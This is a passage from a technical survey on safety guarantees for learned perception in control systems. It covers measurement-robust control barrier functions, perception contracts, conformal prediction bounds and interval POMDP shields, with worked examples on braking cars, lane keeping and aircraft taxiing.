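Control theorists have their own version of this argument, and their theorem does reach the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider a system that moves according to x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u is the action. Safety means that a function h(x) never becomes negative. The rate of change of h is

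L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,

where the first term comes from the system's own motion and the second from the action. The function h is a control barrier function if there is always an action that keeps this rate above −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A controller that always picks such an action may let h fall quickly while h is large, but h cannot fall at all once it reaches zero.

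This condition requires the true state. If the controller only has an estimate x̂, with an error of at most ε, Dean and colleagues require

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(ℓ_f + ℓ_α + ℓ_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

ℓ_f, ℓ_α and ℓ_g are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast L_f h, α(h) and L_g h can change as the state changes. Replacing x̂ with the true state, which is at most ε away, can therefore worsen the original condition by no more than the amount subtracted in the robust condition. If the robust condition holds at the estimate, the original condition holds at the true state, and the true system stays safe. The limit ε may differ from image to image.

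Suppose a robot approaches a wall at a speed u, which the controller sets directly. Here h is the gap d in metres, and α(h) is h per second. With exact perception, the robot may move at up to d metres per second. If the perceived gap d̂ may be off by up to 0.5 metres, the robust condition becomes u ≤ d̂ − 0.5. At a perceived gap of 10 metres, the limit drops from 10 to 9.5 metres per second. In this simple case, the method subtracts the maximum error from the perceived gap, as the repaired guard does. In systems where an action's effect depends on the state, the term with ‖u‖ also discourages strong actions, because the controller may mispredict their effects.

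The theory also shows how accurate perception has to be. A function h that works with exact perception still works if, at every safe state x, the error limit is below the larger of

‖L_g h(x)‖ / 2ℓ_g and (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / 2(ℓ_f + ℓ_α).

The left expression is large where actions strongly affect h, and the right is large where the system is far from danger or already moving away from it. The factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be ε away from the true state, and the controller must allow for another ε around the estimate. Engineers can use this result to decide where the detector needs the most training data.

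This theorem fills the gap in VSRL's proof, but its own assumptions are demanding:

- Each image determines the state exactly. This excludes the tail lights that look the same at 20 and at 40 metres, and the pedestrian behind the van.
- Each state produces exactly one image, so the light cannot change unless it is part of the state.
- The engineer knows f, g and the Lipschitz constants.
- The controller reacts continuously and can use actions of any strength, but a car brakes only so hard and its camera takes pictures at intervals.

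In practice, the computer may find no action that satisfies the robust condition. Dean and colleagues add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition with a penalty. They acknowledge that the relaxed controller may not keep the system safe. The slack variable serves the same purpose as the fallback in the repaired argument, but without a proof that the chosen action is safe.

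The experiment used a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When the measured pitch was shifted by a constant 0.2, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside. The result was the same when a simple regression model, trained on 800 labelled images, estimated the pitch from a virtual camera. These results support the method, but the largest error in the robust run with the camera was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the controller allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run. The Lipschitz constants were also estimated from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope in between.

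### Controlling the system so that perception stays accurate

The approaches so far take ε as given. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) instead design the controller to help keep the error small. They assume that perception is accurate at the training points and gets worse at a limited rate as the system moves away from them. Perception errors push the system away from the training points, which increases the errors. The controller has to be insensitive enough to perception errors to stop this feedback from growing.

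Suppose the error is at most 0.1 metres at the training points and grows by at most 0.2 metres for each metre of distance from them. The planned route stays within 0.5 metres of the training points, and an error of e pushes the car at most 2e off its route. The largest error then satisfies

e ≤ 0.1 + 0.2(0.5 + 2e),

so it is at most a third of a metre, and the car stays within about 1.17 metres of the training points. If the controller were more sensitive, so that an error of e could push the car 5e off its route, the inequality would become e ≤ 0.2 + e. This is true for every e and gives no limit at all. The theorem has the same structure. It guarantees a limit on the error if the controller's sensitivity is low enough for the system to stay in the region where the assumed rate of growth is valid. Dean and colleagues also show that this is not just excessive caution, by constructing cases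 in which the system becomes unstable when the controller is too sensitive.

In tests with dashboard images from CARLA, controllers designed this way stayed close to the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed. However, the theorem requires known linear dynamics, and the simulated vehicle moved like a point with two independent coordinates, which is much simpler than the motion of a car that steers. The researchers also had to use dense samples around the training points to estimate how fast errors grow.

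This method is hard to combine with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by exploring unfamiliar situations. A guard could treat distance from the detector's training data as a further safety constraint, but it would then block some of that exploration.

### Larger errors

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out that a system with an ordinary control barrier function may have no valid measurement-robust one, and that larger errors make one harder to find. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) studies a related method that adds tunable safety terms. Beyond a certain level of uncertainty, the method guarantees only that the system stays within an inflated safe set, which includes some states that are unsafe under the original rule. Raising the safety terms strengthens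 the guarantee, but very high values make the controller react sharply to tiny changes in the state.

Requiring one action to be safe for every possible state can also stop the robot unnecessarily, and the repaired guard shares this drawback. Suppose an obstacle is almost straight ahead, and the detector cannot determine whether it is slightly to the left or right. Steering left and steering right are each safe in only one of these cases, so the guard stops the robot even though there is room to pass on either side. Rober and colleagues found this kind of indecision in simulations.

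Their compromise divides the barrier condition into two parts. For the system's own motion, the controller uses the worst state the error limit allows. For the effect of the action, it uses the estimated state, which lets the robot commit to one side. The computer then calculates how much weaker the action's effect could be in any other possible state. If the remaining margin covers this difference, the action is certified safe for the true state. Otherwise there is no guarantee, although a guard could run the calculation before the robot moves and use a fallback if the margin is too small. A neural network they trained to replace the worst-case calculation guided a four-legged robot through obstacles, with position errors that led to collisions under a standard filter, but this version has no certificate.

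All these methods need a valid error limit, and a fixed limit is most likely to fail on unfamiliar images. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) notes that earlier tests of measurement-robust functions used constant offsets or simple regression models, not the deep networks that tend to fail on such images. It replaces the fixed ε with a margin that grows with the network's uncertainty, which can be measured by how much several separately trained networks disagree. The margin's scale is the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in labelled calibration data, after outliers are removed. The method kept a small race car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation. Yun and Azizan describe this as empirical assurance only, and networks trained on the same data can all agree on the same wrong position.

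## Perception contracts, before deployment and at run time

A fixed error bound ε applies the same limit in every state, but many large errors are harmless. If the nearest obstacle is 200 metres away and the detector reports 150, a car travelling at 10 metres per second can still take any action safely. A perception contract replaces ε with a set of permitted perceived values for each true state. The set has to be small enough that the controller stays safe whichever of those values it receives. Researchers can prove that a contract meets this condition, but so far they have only tested whether real perception modules stay within one.

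### Conformance and correctness

Let h(x, e) be the value that the perception module outputs in true state x and environment e, where e stands for the light, the weather and anything else that affects the image. If the controller receives a perceived value y, it chooses the action g(y), and the plant model f gives the next state, f(x, g(y)). Let J be an invariant. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a perception contract as a map M from true states to sets of perceived values that meets two conditions:

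- Conformance: for every x that satisfies J and every environment e on an agreed list, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x that satisfies J and every y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) satisfies J.

Safety follows by induction. If the true state satisfies J, conformance guarantees that the module's output is in M(x), and correctness then guarantees that the next state satisfies J too. As in the repaired VSRL argument, the induction is over the true state, so jitter does not break it. It also requires the same premises about the starting state and the plant model. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, prove a more general version that also covers controllers with memory.

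Either condition is easy to meet alone, but finding a contract that meets both is hard. Every module conforms to a contract that permits all values, and a contract that permits only the true value is correct for any controller that is safe with perfect perception.

The fixed bound is the special case in which M(x) contains every value within ε of x, with the same ε at every x. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and accelerates if the perceived gap is at least 11.914 metres, which is the 11.414 metres that acceleration requires plus a margin of 0.5 metres. Otherwise, it brakes fully. A contract of ±0.5 metres is correct for this controller because the true gap is at least 11.414 metres whenever the car accelerates, and full braking always preserves the invariant.

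Now suppose fog increases the detector's errors to ±2 metres. At a true gap of 11 metres, the perceived gap can be as large as 13 metres, so the car may accelerate without the 11.414 metres it needs. The detector conforms to the ±2 contract, but the contract is not correct. An engineer could remove fog from the list of environments or raise the threshold to 13.414 metres. With the higher threshold, the car may brake in fog even when the true gap is over 15 metres.

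A contract can also permit much larger errors than ±0.5 metres and still be correct for the original controller:

| True gap at 10 m/s | Overestimates a correct contract can permit |
|---|---|
| 10 m | Less than 1.914 m |
| 11 m | Less than 0.914 m |
| 11.4 m | Less than 0.514 m |
| 11.414 m or more | Any |

The contract can also permit any underestimate, since an underestimate can at worst make the car brake. The half-metre limit therefore matters only for overestimates when the true gap is just under 11.414 metres. However, a detector can conform to this contract without being useful, since one that always reported a gap of zero would conform but keep the car from making progress.

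### Sizing the contract from the safety rule

An engineer can find the largest set that the safety rule allows, then measure how often the detector's output falls inside it. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* for a simulated electric car in a 4-metre-wide lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further steps use them to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. The steering controller uses only these two numbers.

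Hsieh and colleagues considered states up to 1.2 metres and 15 degrees off centre, and divided them into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, they built the contract in three steps:

1. They used linear regression on labelled images to predict the average perceived value from the true one. The result becomes the centre of the permitted set, so the contract allows for a detector that, say, usually places the car too far left.
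2. A solver found the perceived value closest to this centre that would make the controller break the invariant.
3. They set the radius of the permitted set just below that distance.

This took about 7 to 10 seconds per cell. The resulting contract is correct by construction, but only for the controller as a mathematical function, so Hsieh and colleagues also used the program verifier CBMC to check the controller's C code together with the contract.

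The researchers then measured conformance on at least 300 simulated images per cell. With a grid of 160 cells, more than 90% of the outputs in several cells were inside the contract. Conformance was very low near the lane centre, even though a car there is in no danger, because the invariant required that the car's tracking error, which combines distance and heading, never grow. A perfectly centred car breaks that rule after the slightest misreading. When the researchers used an invariant that only capped the tracking error, the low scores near the centre disappeared. Scores stayed low in the corners of the grid, where the truly unsafe states are.

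Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the measured share can be from the true one. With n independent images, the true share is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured share minus

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 300 images and δ = 0.1, the margin of error is 0.062, so a measured share of 95% supports a true share of at least 88.8%. Hsieh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the car is safe in the cells with high scores on the grounds that the contract probably covers all the detector's outputs there. The controller makes ten decisions a second, so at 90% conformance an output would fall outside the contract about once a second. Most of these outputs may be harmless, but the proof does not cover them. The researchers themselves warn elsewhere in the paper against reading the measured share as a probability that the system is safe.

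### Contracts that are not round

The sets in that study are discs, which permit equal errors in every direction. This is needlessly strict in cases like the braking example, where only overestimates are dangerous. Astorga and colleagues instead describe contracts with decision trees, in which each branch compares a sum or difference of true and perceived values with a constant.

Their program starts from pairs of true and perceived values that are known to preserve the invariant, and learns a tree that permits all of them. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds the pair as a negative example, learns a new tree, and repeats the search until the solver finds no more such pairs.

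One of the learned trees applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the lane centre and pointing back towards it. If the errors in distance (in metres) and heading (in radians) add up to less than 0.163, the heading error also has to be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. A positive heading error makes the car steer away from the centre. This branch has no other requirements, so it sets no limit on negative heading errors.

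Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 labelled images from the same kind of simulated lane keeping, divided into 40 regions. They found a contract for every region, for speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second and an invariant that tolerates small deviations near the centre. In 10 of the regions, some of the detector's outputs were unsafe, so the contract had to exclude them. In a comparison at constant speed, the discs contained on average only 51% of the safe training outputs in such regions, while the trees contained practically all of them. Learning a tree took over 90 seconds per region, compared with 5 for a disc.

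They tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives. In the regions where all training outputs had been safe, the contracts correctly classified about 99.9% of new outputs as preserving or breaking the invariant. In the mixed regions, the figure was 80% to 89%, depending on which features the tree used.

Even the correctness half has a small gap. The solver sometimes returned counterexamples that the contract already excluded, because of rounding and approximated trigonometric functions. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract when the solver could find no genuine counterexamples, which they acknowledge is not technically a proof. They consider a proof of conformance impossible because nobody has formally described which images correspond to which true state.

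Testing against a contract reveals more than watching whether the car stays in its lane. In one image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but LaneNet found only two lanes, so the system estimated that the car was in the left one and did not correct its heading. This mistake would break the invariant at a higher speed but not at a low one, so a slow test drive would have passed if the testers had checked only the invariant. The output violates the contract at any speed, because correctness has to hold for all the speeds the model allows. Testers need the car's true position to check the contract, so they have to drive somewhere with additional position sensors.

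### Sizing the contract from data

The alternative is to make the set large enough to hold a chosen share of the detector's outputs, then check whether the controller is safe with it. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) took this approach for a simulated aircraft that lands using its camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment has two parameters, the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

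The safety requirement is that the aircraft be inside a specified box at each time, with the boxes shrinking along the approach path. Correctness means that the reachable set, computed with every output the contract permits, never leaves these boxes. If part of the set leaves them, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups and drops the lighting conditions with the largest perception errors. It then learns a new contract from what remains and repeats the check. If the whole reachable set is outside the box at some time, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

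After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a contract that passed. It had removed most conditions with very dim or very bright ambient light, but also a patch of nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the runway points. In some dim conditions, sunlight lit the runway well enough for the aircraft to land. The remaining lighting conditions therefore do not form a simple range, and an engineer who tested one parameter at a time could easily have missed both effects.

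The contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled outputs, which is enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the true share is above 90%, but the safety proof requires 100%. In 30 simulated landings under the conditions that the algorithm kept, the aircraft always met the requirement. One flight still left the computed reachable set, which would be impossible if the detector's outputs always stayed within the contract. With only 30 landings, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is almost 10%. Under the conditions that the algorithm had removed, 8 of 10 landings failed, so the algorithm was good at finding dangerous lighting.

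Li and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a drone that flies through gates in a simulated copy of their laboratory. Perception was so sensitive to fog and darkness that they aimed for only 70% conformance. All 20 flights under the remaining conditions were safe, compared with 1 of 20 outside them. In these flights, 93.6% of the outputs were inside the contract, compared with 72.4% on the training samples. The measured share evidently depends heavily on which states and conditions the testers sample.

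Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later extended contracts to stability in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. They used a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target. The function must decrease for every perceived value that the contract permits, so the system approaches the target as well as staying safe.

### From a perceived value to the possible states

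The car cannot check any of these contracts directly while driving, because M(x) depends on the true state x and the car has only the perceived value y. The preimage of the contract, written M⁻¹(y), is the set of all states x for which y is in M(x). If the module conforms to the contract, the true state must be in this set.

With a contract of ±0.5 metres, the preimage is the set U from the repaired VSRL argument, which contains every true gap within half a metre of the perceived gap. If the error can instead be up to 10% of the true gap, a perceived gap of 11 metres could come from any true gap between 10 metres (11/1.1) and about 12.2 metres (11/0.9), so the set is no longer centred on the perceived value.

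An inverse perception contract is a function, learned from data, that maps a perceived value to a set of possible true values. Sun and colleagues used such a function to produce the ellipsoids that guided their quadcopter to its landing pad. They trained a small network on 5,000 measurements, penalizing ellipsoids that missed the true position and also penalizing large ellipsoids. Without the size penalty, the network could have avoided misses by outputting ellipsoids too large to be useful. Computing an ellipsoid took about 3 milliseconds on the quadcopter's small onboard computer.

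The drawback of learning the inverse directly is that its error rate depends on how common each state is in the data. In the earlier example, tail lights look the same at 20 and 40 metres. If the detector reports 40 metres in both cases and conforms to a contract, the preimage of 40 must contain both distances. But if only one car in a thousand has the narrow lights, an inverse contract that always leaves out 20 metres would be wrong just 0.1% of the time overall, yet fail every time the car came up behind one of these vehicles.

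### Correcting perception while driving

Miao and colleagues' method takes the set of possible states, picks the riskiest one that still satisfies the invariant, and replaces the controller's input with the perceived value that would be exactly right for that state. For braking, the riskiest state has the shortest gap. If the set runs from 11.2 to 12.2 metres, the controller receives 11.2. A controller with no margin of its own compares this with 11.414 and brakes. If no state in the set satisfies the invariant, one of the assumptions must already be false.

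The corrected system provably preserves the invariant if the detector conforms to the contract and the controller is safe with perfect perception. The proof also requires a measure of risk such that any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. Gaps meet this requirement at a given speed, because braking that works at 10 metres also works at 12.

Steering does not fit so well. If risk is measured as distance from the lane centre, two cars near opposite edges of the lane can be equally risky, but steering right keeps one in its lane and sends the other out. This matters only if the set of possible states includes both sides, as in the left-or-right indecision that Rober and colleagues found. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error, and do not prove that the measure meets the requirement.

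The method was tested in CARLA on a car that had to follow another vehicle and keep its lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception module, which combined LaneNet with the object detector YOLO, it was safe only in the 9 scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

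The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios safe, or 73%, and left the 9 safe ones safe. On average, the corrected car took 2.8% longer than a car with perfect perception, so it was not staying safe by crawling along or stopping. The benefit varied greatly between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
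| Kinematic | 15 of 15 |

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had been outside the computed set in each case. The sets came from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, rather than from a verified contract. They trained the network on about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived values and sampled its outputs many times to get a set of possible states. The 12 failures do not contradict the theorem, because its main premise is that the set contains the true state. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the theorem does not explain all the successes either. A car can evidently avoid failure when some sets are wrong, and the differences between controllers suggest that some tolerate wrong sets much better than others.

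### Monitors and the errors they miss

A contract covers only the listed environments, so the system has to detect when it leaves them. An assumption monitor estimates at run time whether a condition the proof relies on holds. A monitor trained to detect fog could switch the braking car from the 11.914-metre threshold to the 13.414-metre one. It does not need the true gap, but it can detect only conditions that someone has anticipated.

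Mitsch and Platzer's model monitor compares the observed motion with the plant model and needs no list of conditions. It can reveal some perception errors as well as weak brakes. Suppose a detector reports every gap as 10% too long, and the car approaches a parked truck at 10 metres per second. In two seconds the true gap shrinks by 20 metres, but the perceived gap shrinks by 22. If jitter can add at most half a metre of error to each reading, it accounts for only 1 metre of the 2-metre difference, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the truck might be moving, the alarm is no longer justified, because a truck reversing at 1 metre per second would produce the same readings.

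A constant error produces no mismatch. Suppose the parked truck carries pipes that stick out 2 metres behind its tail lights, and the detector measures the distance to the lights. When the pipes are 11 metres away, the perceived gap is 13 metres, and the car accelerates. A tenth of a second later, both the true and the perceived gap are 1.01 metres shorter, as the plant model predicts. The equations of motion constrain only the differences between successive gaps, and a constant error doesn't change those differences. The model monitor therefore raises no alarm before the car hits the pipes.

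The fog monitor does not raise an alarm either, because the air is clear. Conformance tests would have revealed the error only if the test images had included a truck loaded like this one. The car needs another measurement with a different source of error, such as a radar that detects the pipes themselves. If the guard always acts on the shorter of the two gaps, only one sensor has to be right.

How much the radar helps depends on whether the two sensors fail together. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies how to combine monitors of assumptions that are joined by "and" or "or". Suppose the monitors report 95% confidence in the camera and 90% in the radar, and these figures are calibrated, meaning that each sensor is right that often when its monitor reports that confidence. If the failures are independent, at least one sensor is right 99.5% of the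 time. If the radar also fails whenever the camera does, perhaps in heavy rain, that figure drops to 95%, and the chance that both are wrong rises from 0.5% to 5%. The paper assumes that the monitored assumptions are conditionally independent, and suggests copulas, functions that describe how random quantities depend on each other, as a way to drop that assumption.

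## Statistical bounds on perception error

A statistical bound limits how often a detector makes large errors but does not rule them out. Hunt and colleagues reject this kind of guarantee, writing that safety with high probability is "generally not sufficient in safety-critical settings". Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) prefer statistical bounds in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, because worst-case bounds on perception errors "may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions".

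Both objections are fair. Data alone cannot establish the ε that VSRL assumes. If an engineer assumes it anyway, the system still has an unknown probability of failure. A statistical bound has a known failure probability, but that probability is usually far too high for a car.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to find a bound that a new example will satisfy with a chosen probability. It treats the detector as a black box and needs no description of the images. An engineer takes N images that played no part in training, computes the detector's error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the bound may fail with probability α, it is the k-th smallest error, where

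k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the error on a new image is at most 0.4 metres with probability at least 95%.

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration errors, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. If k is greater than N, the method gives no finite bound, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest error among them.

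The ranking argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but successive frames from a drive at dusk are not, because the later frames are darker and tend to have larger errors. The training images don't have to be exchangeable with the calibration and test images, so an engineer can train a detector on synthetic images and calibrate it on a few hundred labelled photographs.

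The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new images. With 99 calibration examples, the true coverage (the share of new images on which the bound holds) typically differs by about 2 percentage points from one calibration set to another. Coverage can vary much more between states. Suppose 10% of an aircraft's images come from near the edge of the taxiway, and the bound holds on half of these and all of the rest. Coverage is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 95%, but the bound fails on half of the images from near the edge, where a mistake is most dangerous.

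### From one image to a whole run

A guard that checks ten images a second relies on 30 bounds in three seconds. If each holds with probability 95% and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one bound fails is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785.

Real errors often occur together. If the same glare affects all 30 images, the bounds may all fail at once or not at all, and the probability of any failure stays near 5%. An engineer who does not know how the errors cluster can use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total at 5% over 30 images, each bound must hold with probability 99.83%. That takes at least 599 calibration examples, and with exactly 599 the bound is the largest error among them. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 images and would need at least 119,999 examples. Geng, Waite and colleagues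 (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that bounds obtained this way become too loose to be practical as runs get longer.

The engineer can instead treat each run as one example. They record N runs, take the largest error in each, and apply the quantile formula to these N numbers. Nineteen runs are enough for a bound that holds, with 95% probability, for all the images in a new run. The errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. The drawback is that a single bad moment sets the bound for the whole run. If errors reach 2 metres whenever the car faces a low sun, the guard has to allow for 2 metres everywhere.

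A bound for whole runs fits the repaired VSRL argument, which requires the true state to be in the set U at every image. If there is a 95% probability that this holds throughout a run, and the other premises hold, the run is safe with at least 95% probability. But the engineer calculates the guard's margin from the perception errors, and the margin affects how the car drives, which affects the images and therefore the errors.

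The engineer can avoid this circularity by fixing the margin first, then counting the runs in which an error exceeds it. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million contains such an error, they would need about three million independent runs without one. This supports Hunt and colleagues' doubts about statistical evidence, at least for rare failures.

### Replacing the camera with a table of error rates

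A bound on perception errors ignores the fact that many errors do no harm. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead estimate how often each kind of error occurs and calculate how often the whole system fails. They studied Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways, in which the TaxiNet network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. They divided both quantities into a few classes and compared the network's output with the truth on 11,108 images. The result is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network mistakes each class for another. These are the counts for heading:

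| True class | Perceived as 0 | Perceived as 1 | Perceived as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimated probability. When the true class is 0, the network outputs 0 with probability 0.675 and 1 with probability 0.304. When the true class is 1, it outputs 0 with probability 0.043.

These probabilities replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a perceived state at random from the table row for the true state, the controller chooses an action, and the plant model moves the aircraft. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation is feasible because the table stays small however large the network is.

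The estimated probabilities may be wrong because of sampling error. The network never mistook class 1 for class 2 in 2,101 images, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero, although its true rate could be as high as about 0.14%. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues also used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the probability that the system fails.

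The model also draws the error at each step independently, a weakness the interval does not cover. If the aircraft stays in heading class 0, the probability under the model of reading it as class 1 ten times in a row is 0.304¹⁰, or about 1 in 150,000. A shadow that stays in view for a second could make such a run much more common. Repeated errors in one direction are also more likely to steer an aircraft off the taxiway than scattered ones.

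The same concern applies to an added run-time check, which uses rules extracted from the network to identify images on which the network is likely to be accurate. 82.1% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. If failures were independent, three in a row would happen only 0.6% of the time. But glare that causes the first failure will probably cause the next two as well, so the aircraft may abort much more often than the model predicts.

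Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent, representative samples from a fixed distribution. They call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important.

### The conformal shield

A model of this kind predicts how often a system will fail, but does not block actions. Scarbro and colleagues used conformal prediction to build a guard for the same taxiing task, using images they collected from a small robot in a simulator. They divided distance from the centreline into five classes and heading into three, which gives 15 states. They used 60% of their 5,500 images to train the network, 10% to validate it, 15% to calibrate the conformal method and 15% for testing.

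For a classifier, conformal prediction produces a set of classes. The "error" on a calibration image can be one minus the probability that the network gave to the true class. The quantile formula gives a cut-off, and the prediction set for a new image contains every class whose error would be at most that cut-off. With 95% coverage, the set contains the true class for at least 95% of new images. The sets tend to contain one class for clear images and more for ambiguous ones.

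Scarbro and colleagues used PRISM to compute which actions are safe in each state, assuming perfect perception. An action is permitted in a state if taking it, and then making the best possible choices, keeps the aircraft's probability of failing within the next five steps at or below λ. The conformal shield then allows an action only if it is permitted in every state in the prediction set.

Sometimes no action passes, as when the obstacle could be slightly to the left or to the right. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck and end the run. A real aircraft could stop, take another image or alert a person, but they do not model these responses.

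The experiments used coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% over runs of up to 30 steps, and compared the conformal shield with a guard that trusted the network's single best guess. The shield generally reduced the probability of failure, and higher coverage reduced it further. But higher coverage also makes the prediction sets larger, so the aircraft got stuck more often. Runs ending early explain only part of the reduction in failures, since at 95% coverage the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the best-guess guard.

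The safety theorem does not apply to these experiments. It says that if perception is perfect, the start is safe and the aircraft never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

Even with perfect perception, this bound is weak. The strictest λ in the experiments was 0.1, which gives a bound of 96% over 30 steps. To bring it down to 5%, λ would have to be about 0.0017.

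Scarbro and colleagues do not establish a guarantee for imperfect perception. Their calibration images were meant to represent an aircraft that chooses actions at random without a shield. A shielded aircraft visits different states, so its images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. They suggest collecting new images with the shield on, recalibrating, and repeating the process. But each recalibration changes the shield and therefore the states the aircraft visits, and they have not shown that repeating the process would lead to a guarantee.

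### Changes in the states and changes in the images

The difficulty with the guard is an example of policy-caused shift, in which a new policy changes how often the system visits each state. In the earlier taxiway example, the bound held on half of the images taken near the edge and all of those taken elsewhere. If a new policy spends 40% of its time near the edge instead of 10%, coverage falls from 95% to 80%, even though the detector's accuracy in each state has not changed.

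Deployment shift changes the images that each state produces. Suppose the aircraft still spends 10% of its time near the edge, but dusk reduces coverage from 50% to 20% there and from 100% to 90% elsewhere. Overall coverage then falls to 83%.

Measuring error rates separately for each true state corrects for policy-caused shift, as it does for test scores on synthetic images. If the rate of misreading one heading as another is 4.3%, it should stay the same however often the aircraft takes that heading. This is only approximately true when the states are broad classes. For example, if five equal classes cover a taxiway 16 metres wide, each spans 3.2 metres. A policy that keeps to the outer side of a class may have a different error rate from one that keeps to the inner side, although the model assigns both the same state.

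Separate rates do not help with deployment shift, because the rates change. The engineer then needs labelled images from the new conditions, or a reason to think the rates can change only by a limited amount.

### Guarding with intervals

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal built a guard that uses a separate error rate for each pair of true state and observation. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the controller receives observations instead of the true state. They calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for each pair. In the heading table, the network misclassified class 1 as class 0 in 91 of 2,101 images, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 5.3%.

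The TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 observations, so it needs 256 intervals. For all of them to contain the true rates with 95% probability, the union bound requires each to hold with probability about 99.98%, which makes each interval wider than a single 95% interval would be.

Scarbro and Mangal's claim that the intervals make the model robust to deployment shift is true of sampling error, which they count as a kind of deployment shift, but too optimistic about changes in light or weather. The width of an interval depends on the number of images, not on how much conditions might change. With ten times as many images and the same proportion of errors, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.1% to 4.6%. If dusk raised the true error rate to 10%, neither interval would contain it, and more daytime images would only narrow the interval around the daytime rate.

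While the system runs, the guard maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Because the error rates are known only as intervals, many beliefs are consistent with the same history, and the guard has to account for all of them.

Suppose there are two states, and a proposed action is safe only in state 1. The probability of state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera then produces an observation whose probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

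(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538,

and the highest is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.871.

The guard compares the lower value with a threshold β. It permits the action if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A guard that used the midpoint of each interval would get 0.727 and permit the action in both cases.

Computing the exact set of beliefs soon becomes infeasible because the number of worst-case combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. The guard therefore uses linear programming to compute only lower and upper bounds on the probability of each state. The resulting set contains every possible belief but also some impossible ones, so the guard may block a safe action.

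### What the interval guarantee is worth

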